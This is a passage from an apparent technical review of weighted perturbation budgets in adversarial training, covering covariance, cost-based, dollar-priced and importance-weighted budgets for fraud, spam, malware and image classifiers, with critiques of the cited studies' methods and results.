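The table gives the lengths of four changes to loan amount and repayment period in the German credit data. The changes are in standard deviations, and the lengths take into account the correlation of 0.62 between the two features.

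| Change in amount | Change in repayment length | Uniform L2 length | Mahalanobis length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | 1.41 | 1.11 |
| +1 | −1 | 1.41 | 2.29 |
| +1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| +1 | +0.62 | 1.18 | 1.00 |

A larger loan with a shorter repayment period is about twice as far from the original as a larger loan with a longer one. Raising only the amount also moves the loan farther from the original than raising both features equally. The shortest move that raises the amount by one standard deviation also lengthens the repayment period by 0.62 standard deviations, as expected from the correlation between the two features.

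The exact training attack uses the correlation too. When S has nonzero off-diagonal entries, the attack on a loss with gradient g is δ = εSg/√(gᵀSg). If the loss depends only on the amount, so that g = (1, 0), the attack at ε = 1 is (1, 0.62), which changes the repayment period even though it doesn't affect the loss. The update that Erdemir and colleagues publish only shortens the gradient step, so it gives (0.78, 0) and leaves the repayment period unchanged.

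Their definition of Ω is also correct only for some factorizations of the inverse covariance S⁻¹. They write S⁻¹ = UᵀU and set Ω = Uᵀ, so ‖Ωδ‖₂² equals δᵀUUᵀδ. This is the squared Mahalanobis length if U is symmetric, for example, but setting Ω = U works for every U. If U is upper triangular, as it usually is when computed by Cholesky factorization, Ω = Uᵀ gives an ellipsoid with the right axis lengths but the wrong orientation. In the loan example, it assigns the first two changes lengths of 1.29 and 2.20 instead of 1.11 and 2.29.

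Estimating S takes more data than estimating standard deviations. For EMBER's 2,381 features, S contains 2,835,771 distinct variances and covariances. S also has no inverse if some combination of features never varies. EMBER's 256 byte-entropy features form a normalized histogram, so their total never varies if they sum to exactly 1 in every file. The usual substitute, the pseudo-inverse, gives zero weight to a direction without variance, so the attack could change that total without limit. Adding a small number λ to each diagonal entry of S prevents this by giving such a direction a radius of ε√λ.

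The covariance budget also loses part of the appeal of standardization, because each feature can still move but some combinations of features hardly can. With a correlation of 0.99 and ε = 1, two features can move in opposite directions by only about 0.07 standard deviations each. This limit is right if the combination is impossible, for example because it would violate an accounting identity. If the combination is only rare among honest applicants, a fraudster may choose it for that reason, and the model will have had little training against it.

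### The covariance of the class to imitate

Erdemir and colleagues perturb only the malicious class during training, since an attacker has no reason to disguise a harmless program. They try two covariance matrices, one from all the training data and one from the benign class alone. They argue that the benign-only matrix directs the perturbations toward the class the attacker wants to imitate. In most of their tests, both versions have a higher defense success rate than the uniform budget.

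The budget itself doesn't support the argument for the benign-only matrix. A covariance matrix describes how records vary around their mean, but not where that mean is. If the budget allows a perturbation δ, it also allows −δ, so it permits moves away from benign files as well as toward them. The direction comes from the gradient of the loss, and the matrix only changes how far a perturbation can move along an axis.

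And along the line between the two classes, the matrix from all the data may have more room. If a share p of the records is malicious and Δ is the difference between the class means, then

S_all = (1 − p)S_benign + pS_malicious + p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ

The last term adds variance along that line. For example, a feature might have a standard deviation of 1 in each class and class means 2 apart, with equal numbers of records in the two classes. Its variance over all the data is then 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The full matrix gives this feature a radius of 1.41ε, while the benign-only matrix gives it ε. The benign-only matrix is better justified when malicious records vary in ways that benign records do not, because it leaves out that variation.

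### The consistency theorem

Erdemir and colleagues claim that this budget not only respects correlations but also makes the altered records realistic, and they support the claim of realism with a theorem. The theorem adapts a definition from Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020). *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* calls an altered record x + δ consistent if its probability, given its class label, exceeds a threshold. A record with a fractional number of children fails this test. So does a record with a year of birth later than the year of death, because the combination is impossible even though each value is possible on its own.

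The adapted definition replaces the probability with the density of a Gaussian, or normal, distribution that has mean zero and covariance S. An adversarial example is γ-consistent if its density is at least γ. The theorem states that if the Mahalanobis length of δ is at most ε, then

0 < √(2C − 2 log γ) ≤ ε

where C is the logarithm of the density at the peak. In the proof, the log-density of the adversarial example is C − ½δᵀS⁻¹δ. But that is the log-density at the perturbation δ. For the altered record, with μ as the class mean, it should be

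C − ½(x + δ − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(x + δ − μ)

The two agree for every δ only if x = μ, meaning the original record is exactly average. Assuming a mean of zero doesn't make them agree. Standardization gives the whole dataset a mean of zero, but the separate classes generally have other means, and most records are some distance from both the overall mean and their class mean.

In the loan data, an applicant whose loan is 0.9 standard deviations above average and whose repayment period is 0.9 below average has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4.3 from the average. Under a Gaussian distribution with two features, 95% of records have a squared distance below 6.0, so this applicant is unusual but not an outlier. A perturbation of (0.44, −0.44) has a Mahalanobis length of 1 and raises the squared distance to 9.4, which makes the altered application 13 times less likely than the original and a clear outlier.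 The opposite perturbation has the same length, and the theorem assigns it the same consistency, but it reduces the squared distance to 1.1 and makes the application almost five times more likely.

The budget limits how much plausibility a record can lose, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level of plausibility. If D is the Mahalanobis distance from the original record to the class mean, then by the triangle inequality the altered record's distance is at most D + ε. Its density can therefore fall by a factor of at most exp(Dε + ε²/2).

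For a typical Gaussian record with d features, D is about √d. With the 31 features of the spam data and ε = 1, the density at such a record can fall by a factor of at most about 430. Densities also vary widely among ordinary records in 31 dimensions, and this fall in log-density is only about 1.5 times the standard deviation of log-density among them. A record that started out typical of its class would therefore usually stay fairly typical. This no longer follows when the starting record is spam and the covariance comes from legitimate accounts, because D can then be much larger than √d, and a slightly perturbed spam account may still look nothing like a legitimate one.

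The measurements that Erdemir and colleagues give in support have the same limitation. For 1,660 adversarial examples from the spam data, they report an average squared Mahalanobis length of 2.1 with the uniform budget and 1.28 with the benign-only covariance budget, and conclude that the second set is more realistic. But these are lengths of δ, which is the quantity the covariance budget limits. Their two-dimensional map of the altered records is better evidence, because it shows where the records themselves lie. On the map, the examples from the covariance budget lie closer to the benign records, though this comparison is made only by eye.

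*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attacks on tabular data, makes the missing check by measuring how far each altered record lies from the data as a whole. It uses a chi-squared threshold to identify outliers, much like the cutoff of 6.0 above. Training could include a similar limit alongside the budget on δ, but a record that begins far outside the threshold may have no permitted perturbation. A Gaussian check would also accept a fractional number of children, since it treats every feature as continuous.

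Whether training needs realistic perturbations is less clear. Liu and colleagues reduced the success of real attacks by training on numbers that may not correspond to any sentence. When Zaro recalculated the dependent features after every step, so that the altered flows satisfied all eight identities, detection changed little. Under the score-querying search at ε = 0.5, the convolutional network's detection rate was 20.7% with recalculation and 18.7% without it, and the transformer's was 65.6% with it and 66.7% without. Neither difference was statistically significant.

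Zaro chose which features could change without regard to their spread. It froze the other 40 because they record the server's replies, protocol fields and other things that the sender doesn't control.

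## Budgets set by what an attacker can change, and at what cost

Zaro's choice reflects the view that a budget should describe what the attacker can do. The features that a sender of malicious traffic can change don't depend on which ones the detector relies on. Robustness usually reduces accuracy, so training a model to withstand changes that nobody can make lowers its accuracy without any benefit. Importance scores also change with the model, whereas the price of a stolen credit card is the same whichever detector a bank uses.

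In this approach, people who know how attackers behave set the radius for each feature. The simplest version is a mask, which specifies only whether an attacker can change each feature.

### Features that padding changes

Erdemir and colleagues based their EMBER mask on attacks against real Windows programs. EMBER contains only computed features, so they obtained malware files from VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, and altered them with the most successful attacks from a competition in evading malware detectors. These attacks add bytes to a file without changing its core functionality. Erdemir and colleagues observed that the added bytes changed only three groups of features: the byte histogram, which records how often each byte value occurs; the byte-entropy histogram, which also takes into account how random the surrounding bytes look; and information about the sections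 that make up a Windows program. The mask is meant to freeze all other features.

They call the mask "best case expert knowledge" and test it on the same attacks used to choose it. Its results therefore show how well a defender can do by knowing the attacks in advance. A fairer test would choose the mask using some attacks and evaluate it on others.

Erdemir and colleagues compare their mask to the conserved features of Tong and colleagues (2019), features that malware can't change without losing its harmful function. But a feature can stay fixed under padding without being necessary to the malware. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) points out that inserting redundant libraries into a program is easier than removing useful ones. An attacker who inserts libraries changes the import features, which the EMBER mask freezes. Conserved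 features should hold up against attacks nobody has tried yet, but the EMBER mask describes only the attacks Erdemir and colleagues had available.

### Four classes of cost

The library example also shows that a yes or no answer is too coarse, because a feature may be easy to raise but hard to lower. Chen and colleagues ask experts to rate the cost of increasing and of decreasing each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. The experts consider how much money a change takes, whether it weakens the attack, and whether it makes the attacker easier to notice.

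Their main example is a detector of spam links on Twitter. A spam link usually leads through a chain of redirects to a landing page with the harmful content. Spammers save money by putting many domains on the same landing servers. Reducing the number of domains per server has a high cost because the spammer must rent more servers from hosts that tolerate crime, while increasing it has a negligible cost. Decreasing the number of tweets from an account also has a negligible cost, but increasing it has a medium cost because an account that tweets too much stands out.

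Each class then gets a limit, set as a share of the feature's maximum value. If the attacker can decrease feature j by at most l_j and increase it by at most h_j, the feature can end up anywhere in [x_j − l_j, x_j + h_j]. These ranges form a box, as they do under a weighted max norm limit, but the box need not be centered on the original record. No weighted norm can describe an off-center box, because ‖Ωδ‖ is the same for δ and −δ.

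Chen and colleagues train ensembles of decision trees, which have no useful gradients for PGD to follow. A tree sorts records by a series of splits, such as "fewer than 12 domains", and ordinary training picks the feature and threshold that best separate the classes. The cost-aware version picks the split that is best after an attack:

1. For a threshold η on feature j, find the records between η − h_j and η + l_j. An attacker can push these across the threshold.
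2. Take these records one at a time and put each on whichever side makes the split worse.
3. Score the resulting split, and keep the feature and threshold with the best score.

The second step is approximate because k movable records have 2^k possible arrangements. In an example with six records, the ordinary split classifies all six correctly, but two are close enough to the threshold for an attacker to move them across it, so accuracy under attack is 67%. Moving the threshold misclassifies one record but puts the other five out of the attacker's reach, so accuracy is 83% with or without an attack.

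### What it costs to evade the trees

Chen and colleagues test the trees against an attacker who knows the model and the cost classes. A solver finds the evasion with the lowest total cost, Σ_j w_j|δ_j|, where the weight w_j depends on the feature's class and the direction of the change. In one of their four sets of weights, w_j is 1, 2 and 4 for the first three classes, and high-cost changes are impossible. A total cost of 0.1 then allows a change of 10% of the range in a negligible-cost feature, or 2.5% in a medium-cost one.

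The spam data contain 186,526 malicious and 236,146 benign tweets, each with 25 features. The table gives results under these feature-change costs for ordinary training, an earlier robust-tree algorithm with a uniform limit, and four of the 19 cost-aware models.

| Limits in training (negligible / low / medium / high) | Accuracy | False positives | Average cost to evade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
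| none | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 |
| uniform, 0.03 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 |
| uniform, 0.05 | 94.5% | 7.3% | 0.133 |
| uniform, 0.10 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 |
| 0.12 / 0.06 / 0.03 / 0 | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 |
| 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.03 / 0.03 | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.104 |
| 0.16 / 0.16 / 0.08 / 0 | 94.5% | 5.9% | 0.109 |
| 0.32 / 0.16 / 0.08 / 0 | 93.9% | 9.6% | 0.034 |

The main result is the evasion cost of 0.106, which is 10.6 times that of the ordinary model. The advantage over uniform limits is less clear. The cost-aware model with limits of 0.09, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03 beats the model with the smallest uniform limit on every measure. But the models with the two larger uniform limits cost more to evade than any of the 19 cost-aware models under all four price lists. When both types of model have 94.5% accuracy, the uniform one costs more to evade, but the cost-aware one raises fewer false alarms.

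Even the clear win may not come from the cost classes, because the uniform models use the older training algorithm. On four standard datasets, where Chen and colleagues gave both algorithms uniform limits, the new algorithm increased the distance needed to evade boosted trees by an average of 25%. On the spam data, evasion cost rose by 13% to 30%, depending on the price list. Distance and cost are different measures, but the gains are similar enough that the new algorithm might explain most of the difference. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the spam data with the new algorithm and a uniform limit, which would settle this.

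The last row shows that larger limits can backfire. In that model, moving any one feature to its limit costs 0.32, so every evasion that costs less than 0.32 lies inside the box that training was meant to protect. The average evasion costs 0.034, so at most 11% of evasions can cost 0.32 or more, and at least 89% lie inside the box. One likely reason is that training protects each split separately, while the attacker only has to find a combination of small changes that defeats the whole ensemble. Chen and colleagues recommend tuning the limits for each application, so experts rank the features, but the sizes of the limits come from trial and error.

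### Prices in dollars

Kireev and colleagues replace the classes with dollar prices. In their fraud dataset of about 600,000 card transactions, changing the device type costs $0.10, a new email address costs $0.20, and a different type of payment card costs $20, roughly the price on US darknet markets at the time. In their home-loan data, a new phone number costs $10, temporarily transferring ownership of a car costs $100, and each extra dollar of stated income costs $1.

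The attacker's bill is the sum of the prices, so the natural budget is a weighted L1 limit:

Σ_i ω_i|δ_i| ≤ ε

Here ω_i is the price of one unit of change to feature i, and ε is the money available to the attacker. Other norms do not give the total cost. Four changes at $50 each cost $200, but their weighted L2 size is only $100. A box with a $100 limit on each feature allows a total cost of up to $100 times the number of features.

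Categories such as card type need an approximation because PGD changes numbers gradually, while the model receives a 1 for the actual type and a 0 for each of the others. If a new card costs $20 and the budget is $10, the training attack can move halfway from one type to another, which is impossible in a real payment. For the same $10, it can also leave the first number at 1 and raise the second from 0 to 1, which represents a payment made with two types of card at once. The approximation includes every change the attacker can afford, but also many that nobody could make.

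In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) remove the second problem by requiring the numbers for each category to add up to 1, and report that the looser version performs significantly worse. They also assign a cost to switching between each pair of values. For example, anyone can switch to a Gmail address, but an rr.com address may be unavailable to new users, so the cost of switching to one is infinite.

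For testing, Kireev and colleagues use a search that makes only real changes. It repeatedly picks the change that most raises the model's score for the attacker's desired class per dollar, until the decision flips or the money runs out. On the fraud data, a $10 limit ruled out a new card and left only the device and email changes, which cost cents. The search still succeeded in 45% of cases, averaged over three undefended models, compared with 68% when spending was unlimited. Much of the attack's success came from features that are almost free to change, which supports giving those features the largest perturbation budgets in training.

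### Protecting the profitable cases

If a defender knows which features an attacker can change, they can drop those features instead of using adversarial training. Kireev and colleagues use a model trained without those features as a baseline, since the kind of attack they consider can't affect it.

| Dataset | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy without changeable features | Random baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
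| Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Card fraud | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

On the Twitter data, dropping the features barely lowers accuracy, so adversarial training cannot improve on it. On the other two datasets, a defended model is worthwhile only if its accuracy stays above the middle column. On the fraud data, a model trained with a fixed budget of $30 already does not meet this condition against attackers who seek a profit.

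Kireev and colleagues compare a fixed budget for every record with a profit-based budget, ε(x) = g(x) − τ, where g(x) is the attacker's potential gain and τ is the smallest profit the attacker will accept. Fixed-budget training worked well on both the card-fraud and home-loan datasets when the defender's budget was at least as large as the attacker's fixed budget. Against attackers who spent more on more valuable targets, fixed-budget training still helped with card fraud but did little for home loans. With a budget of $4,000, it increased the attacker's average profit on some loan models.

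A fixed budget is a poor fit for the loan data because successful attacks on the undefended models brought in an average of $400,000 to $600,000, so an attacker could afford far more than $4,000. With τ = $1 million, an application for $1.2 million gets a budget of $200,000 and an application for $900,000 gets none. Training with this τ reduced the attack success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy, perhaps because it left most applications unaltered. The profit-based budget also protected the models about as well as the fixed one against attackers with a fixed amount to spend. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend it when the defender doesn't know the attacker's aims.

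The prices in these experiments are assumptions, even where they come from market data. Kireev and colleagues also avoid features that depend on each other and treat the ones an attacker can change as independent, which many real systems don't allow.

### Raw records and computed features

Attackers change files, payments and accounts, while the model receives numbers computed from them. Suppose a program has 1,000,000 bytes, 5% of them zeros, and an attacker appends 250,000 more zeros. The share of zeros rises to 24%, and the share of every other byte value falls by a fifth. A separate radius for each share would allow one share to rise while the other 255 stay the same, which padding cannot do.

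This problem is harder in fraud detection. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a feature that counts a card's transactions in the last 24 hours. If a training attack raises the count from 5 to 12, someone would have to move seven other transactions into that period. Each move would also change other counts and totals, and there may be no set of transactions that produces the values the attack needs. Assigning a cost to changes in the count wouldn't help, because a fraudster can't change the count without changing other features.

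Melo and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, put the budget on actions instead. If r is the raw record, a an action and φ the procedure that computes the features, the training attack looks for

max over a with cost(a) ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(φ(r after a)), y)

The attack changes the raw record and recomputes the features before querying the model. If a card's payments in the last hour total $1,200 and the fraudster reduces the current payment from $100 to $50, the total becomes $1,150, and any ratio that uses the total changes too. Switching to another card resets the transaction count to 1.

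Interviews with fraud experts supplied the relative costs, on a scale where doing everything costs 100.

| Action | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Change network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Change location | 4 |
| Shift the time by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Change the amount | up to 26 |
| Use a new card number with otherwise similar details | 33 |
| Use a completely different card | 49 |

These few kinds of action determine how roughly 250 computed features can change. A budget with a separate radius for each feature would treat them as if the fraudster could change each one independently.

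Computed features are hardest to recalculate when an attacker shifts a transaction's time, because the shift changes which transactions fall into each period. Melo and colleagues estimate the new values. For large groups, such as all purchases from one merchant in a month, they look up the average value at the new time. For small groups, they use a separate model to predict the change. They discard the computed features that these methods estimate badly, and report that the detector performs almost as well without them.

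They tested the method on about 34 million online card payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent, with boosted trees as the detector. They measured performance by how much fraud the detector caught across false-positive rates of up to 1%. Without adversarial training, performance fell by about 30% under moderate attacks and to the level of random guessing under the most aggressive ones. Adversarial training prevented most of this loss but reduced performance on unaltered payments by 4% to 7%. Training with a limit of 30, too low to allow any change of card, protected better against small attacks than training with larger limits.

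This answers the objection that a trainer can't search over real actions in a large system. It doesn't show how much propagation adds, because Melo and colleagues don't compare their detector with one trained by perturbing the computed features directly. Their test attacks use the same list of actions and the same estimates as the training attacks, so an error in the estimates would affect both.

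### Wrong prices and new attacks

Every budget in this family depends on an estimate of the attacker. Kireev and colleagues argue that a lower bound on the attacker's costs is enough. If real changes cost at least as much as the defender assumed, the attacker can afford only changes that the training budget already allowed.

The same reasoning gives a safety margin when the estimated prices may be too high. If no estimate is more than k times the true price, then an attacker with ε dollars can make only changes the defender has priced at kε or less, so the defender should train with a budget of kε. Suppose the defender prices a stolen card at $20, but the true price has fallen to $5. A fraudster with $10 can now buy two, so the defender needs a training budget of $40. But in the fraud data, a budget of $30 could already reduce accuracy more than dropping the features would, so removing a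 feature may be better when its price is that uncertain.

Masking a feature amounts to giving it an infinite cost. If an attacker can change the feature after all, a larger budget won't correct the mistake, because training still never perturbs that feature. A large finite cost is therefore safer than a mask unless the change is impossible.

A wrong mask can also leave a model worse off than no adversarial training would. Kireev and colleagues observe that adversarial training reduces the influence of the features that the attack perturbs. The model then has to rely more on the frozen features, which can make it more vulnerable to an attacker who finds a way to change them. Chen and colleagues cite a related result on trees, in which training against attacks that change few features made the model weaker against attacks measured by L1 or L2 distance.

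Small errors in the ranking seem to matter less. Chen and colleagues use four sets of feature costs, which differ mainly in which neighboring classes they merge. For two of the four, the cost-aware model with the highest evasion cost was trained with limits designed for another set. In the table above, for example, the model with limits of 0.16, 0.16, 0.08 and 0 treats negligible and low costs as equal, yet its evasion cost (0.109) is slightly higher than that of the best model designed for the table's costs (0.106), though its accuracy is lower. The experiments don't test serious errors, such as putting a low-cost change in the high-cost class.

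Estimating costs also takes more work as the number of features grows. Experts can sort 25 spam features by hand. For detectors with thousands of features, Chen and colleagues suggest assigning costs to whole groups, or using a uniform limit by default and setting separate limits only for selected features.

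## Larger budgets for features that predict the label

A program can score all 2,381 EMBER features by how well they predict the label, without expert input. Erdemir and colleagues use two such scores, correlations and Shapley values, and give features with higher scores a larger radius. They reason that less important features have less effect on the classifier's output.

The argument for larger budgets is that an attacker gains more by changing features that predict the label. Suppose a spam detector relies heavily on the ratio of an account's followers to the accounts it follows, and hardly at all on the length of the username. In training, changing the username length barely affects the loss, so the model learns little from it, while changing the ratio produces a mistake that a spammer could exploit. A defender should therefore accept lower accuracy to protect the features where attacks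 do the most damage.

This rule changes the attack more under some norms than others. Suppose the loss has gradients of 6, 3 and 1 with respect to three features, and the feature radii are in the same proportion. The table shows how far the exact first-order attack moves each feature relative to the other two.

| Region | Uniform budget | Radii proportional to the gradients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box | 1 : 1 : 1 | 6 : 3 : 1 |
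| L2 | 6 : 3 : 1 | 216 : 27 : 1 |

The exact L2 attack changes sensitive features more even with a uniform budget, and weighting the radii as well puts 89% of the total change into the first feature. The argument is therefore stronger for a box than for the L2 budgets in Erdemir and colleagues' experiments.

### Correlation with the label

The simpler score is the Pearson correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation. For feature i it is

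ρ_i = Σ_k (x_ki − x̄_i)(y_k − ȳ) / √(Σ_k (x_ki − x̄_i)² · Σ_k (y_k − ȳ)²)

where x_ki is the feature's value in record k, y_k is that record's label, and x̄_i and ȳ are the averages. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. In the German credit data, the strongest negative correlation, −0.31, is between the status of the applicant's checking account and credit risk. The weights are proportional to 1/|ρ_i|, so the sign doesn't affect the budget, and checking-account status would get about three times the radius of a feature whose correlation is 0.1.

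For a yes/no label, the correlation has a simple meaning. If a share p of the records has label 1, and the feature's averages in the two classes are m_1 and m_0, then

|ρ_i| = √(p(1 − p)) · |m_1 − m_0| / σ_i

The first factor is the same for all features, so on standardized data correlation weighting makes each feature's radius proportional to the gap between the two classes. This gives the rule some further support, because a spammer who wants an account to pass as legitimate has to change it most where spam and legitimate accounts differ most. The same gap is why other researchers give such features smaller radii, since a large enough change there could make the old label wrong.

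A defender can compute each feature's correlation with the label once, before training. But correlation measures how well a feature predicts the label by itself, while the argument for larger budgets is about the features that the model relies on. A network may ignore a correlated feature or depend on one whose correlation is near zero.

### Shapley values

Shapley values measure how much the model itself relies on each feature. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1951 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the features, and the payoff v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in the set S are known. To estimate v(S), one keeps the features in S at their actual values, fills in the rest with values from other records, and averages the outputs.

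Suppose a spam detector uses two features of an account, its follower ratio and its number of posts per day. The average spam score is 0.40 when neither is known. For one account, knowing only the ratio raises the score to 0.60, knowing only the number of posts raises it to 0.50, and knowing both raises it to 0.90. How much each feature adds depends on which one is revealed first.

| Order | Added by the follower ratio | Added by posts per day |
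| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio first | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Posts first | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The two values add up to 0.50, which is exactly how far this account's score lies above the average. With d features, the Shapley value is the same average over all possible orders:

s_i = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and |S| is its size. The first bracket is the fraction of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

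Erdemir and colleagues use s_i as they use the correlation, setting the weights proportional to 1/|s_i|. If the two values above were the scores for the whole dataset, the weights would be 0.55 and 0.83 after scaling to unit length. The radii at ε = 1 would then be 1.80 and 1.20, a ratio of 3:2.

Calculating exact Shapley values is impractical for most models because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. The 31 features of the spam data already form more than two billion sets. Erdemir and colleagues estimate the values with SHAP, a software package that includes a faster approximation for neural networks.

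### From one account to the whole dataset

SHAP gives a separate value for every feature of every record. The spam training set has 33,083 accounts with 31 features each, which gives about a million values, but the weighted budget needs only 31, one per feature. Erdemir and colleagues define s_i as the Shapley value of feature i and assume that the values are available before training. They do not explain how they combined the values from different records, which records they used, or which trained model the values describe.

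The method of combining a feature's contributions across examples can reverse the ranking of features. Suppose feature A contributes +0.30 to one account's score and −0.28 to another's, while feature B contributes +0.10 to both. Averaging first and then taking the absolute value gives A a score of 0.01 and B a score of 0.10, so B gets ten times the radius of A. Taking absolute values before averaging gives A 0.29 and B 0.10, so A gets almost three times the radius of B. Taking absolute values first is more common, and it fits the argument better because an attacker can exploit a feature whether it raises or lowers the score.

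For a linear model, averaging the Shapley values before taking absolute values gives every feature a score of zero, which leaves the weights undefined. If feature i has the coefficient c_i, its Shapley value for a record is c_i(x_i − x̄_i), where x̄_i is the feature's average, and these values cancel out over the whole dataset. Averaging the absolute values instead gives |c_i| times the feature's mean absolute deviation, which is a sensible measure of how much the feature changes the output.

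Averaging over spam accounts alone is also reasonable, since Erdemir and colleagues perturb only the spam class. In the linear case, the score is then |c_i| times the distance between the feature's spam average and its overall average. This would favor features that distinguish spam from other accounts, and give a small budget to a feature that varies widely within both classes but has the same average in each.

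Anyone trying to reproduce the Shapley results has to guess among these options. With either correlation or Shapley weights, the average defense success rate against the main test attacks was at least as high as the uniform baseline's on all three datasets, at every matched distortion. However, some individual malware attacks evaded the weighted models more often than the uniform one.

The choice of model used to score features also matters because adversarial training changes which features a model relies on. Scores from an ordinary model describe the features an attacker would exploit in that model. If adversarial training reduces reliance on those features, the scores become outdated, but the radii based on them stay the same. One remedy is to recalculate importance during training.

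### Full budgets for important pixels

*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PART, a method for images that keeps the usual budget for the pixels that most influence the classifier and lowers it slightly for the rest.

The first experiment was a small one on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. It gave one quarter of each image a max-norm budget of 6/255 and the other three quarters 12/255. When the smaller budget went to the upper left instead of the lower right, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 76.77% to 78.00%, and accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 46.75% to 47.69%. The total budget was the same in both cases, so the difference came from its placement. The experiment doesn't measure which of the two quarters was more important.

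PART finds important pixels with GradCAM, a method for producing heat maps of what an image classifier uses:

1. Take the outputs of the network's last convolutional layer, which form a stack of small maps A_1, A_2 and so on.
2. For each map A_k, average the gradients of the class score with respect to the map's values. Call this average a_k.
3. Add up the products a_kA_k, and set any negative values to zero.
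4. Enlarge the result to the size of the image, and rescale it so that the highlighted regions have values above 1.

Pixels with values above 1 keep the full budget of 8/255 and the others get 7/255, so no pixel gets more than the uniform budget. In the notation of weighted budgets, this is a max norm with weights of 1 and 8/7, and each image has its own Ω. The first 20 of the 80 training rounds use the uniform budget, because an untrained classifier would produce misleading heat maps.

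The pseudocode in the paper's appendix reverses the rule and lowers the budget where the heat map exceeds 1. The main text agrees with its formula for the mask, so the pseudocode is probably a misprint. But if the experiments followed the pseudocode, the results would be evidence for giving important pixels smaller budgets.

Zhang and colleagues tested PART on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and TinyImagenet-200 (200 classes). They combined it with standard adversarial training and with TRADES and MART, which use different loss functions. The attacks, which could change every pixel by up to 8/255, were PGD with 20 steps, MMA (a faster strong attack), and AutoAttack (a demanding combination of four attacks). Each cell below gives the accuracy without PART and then with it, in percent.

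| Dataset and training | Unaltered images | PGD | MMA | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 82.58 → 83.42 | 43.69 → 43.65 | 41.80 → 41.98 | 41.63 → 41.74 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 78.16 → 79.36 | 48.28 → 48.90 | 45.00 → 45.90 | 45.05 → 45.97 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 76.82 → 78.67 | 49.86 → 50.26 | 45.42 → 45.53 | 45.10 → 45.19 |
| SVHN, standard | 91.06 → 93.14 | 49.83 → 50.34 | 47.68 → 48.08 | 45.48 → 45.67 |
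| SVHN, TRADES | 88.91 → 91.35 | 58.74 → 59.33 | 53.29 → 54.04 | 52.21 → 53.07 |
| SVHN, MART | 89.76 → 91.42 | 58.52 → 58.85 | 52.42 → 52.45 | 49.10 → 49.92 |
| TinyImagenet, standard | 43.51 → 44.87 | 11.70 → 11.93 | 10.66 → 10.96 | 10.53 → 10.76 |
| TinyImagenet, TRADES | 43.05 → 44.31 | 13.86 → 14.08 | 12.62 → 13.01 | 12.55 → 12.84 |
| TinyImagenet, MART | 42.68 → 43.75 | 14.77 → 14.93 | 13.58 → 13.76 | 13.42 → 13.68 |

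Clean accuracy rose by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points. Robust accuracy rose in all but one case, though often by less than half a point. Computing a new heat map for every image in every round increased the training time on CIFAR-10 from 1 hour 15 minutes to 2 hours 11 minutes. Updating the maps only every ten rounds took less time and raised clean accuracy more, by 1.2 to 3.4 points over the baselines, but some robust accuracies fell. The largest drop was 0.49 points under AutoAttack, for MART on CIFAR-10.

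Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack to target PART's method. It allowed changes of 12/255 on the important pixels and 8/255 elsewhere. With 20 PGD steps on CIFAR-10, the PART models kept an advantage of 0.06 points with standard training, 0.56 with TRADES and 0.36 with MART.

The main weakness of the study is that PART also shrinks the total budget. Smaller budgets usually raise clean accuracy, wherever the reduction is made. Zhang and colleagues don't report the natural comparison, a uniform budget between 7/255 and 8/255. When they lowered the smaller budget step by step from 7/255 to 4/255, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell slightly, as would also be expected with a smaller uniform budget. The 0.92-point increase in accuracy under AutoAttack with TRADES on CIFAR-10 is harder to explain this way, since training on weaker attacks usually reduces robustness.

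On SVHN, the attack may change unimportant pixels by less than the intended 7/255. As printed, it applies the mask after every step, and on this dataset it takes ten steps of 1/255. An important pixel that starts unchanged and always moves in the same direction reaches 8/255. For an unimportant pixel that does the same, each step adds 1/255 and then the mask multiplies the total change by 7/8, so the pixel moves only about 5.2/255 in ten steps. On the other two datasets, the steps are twice as long and such a pixel reaches 7/255. This may be one reason why clean accuracy rose most on SVHN with standard training and TRADES.

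The study also did not test a random or reversed mask as a control. Zhang and colleagues tried two alternatives to GradCAM and got almost the same results. That could mean all three methods find the right pixels, or that it hardly matters which pixels get the smaller budget. Testing a random mask with the same number of full-budget pixels would distinguish these explanations.

### Steering the attack within the same limits

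Another measure of importance is the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to a pixel, which shows how much the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. Unlike a correlation, the gradient comes from the model. It takes only one backward pass to compute, which is less computation than a Shapley value needs.

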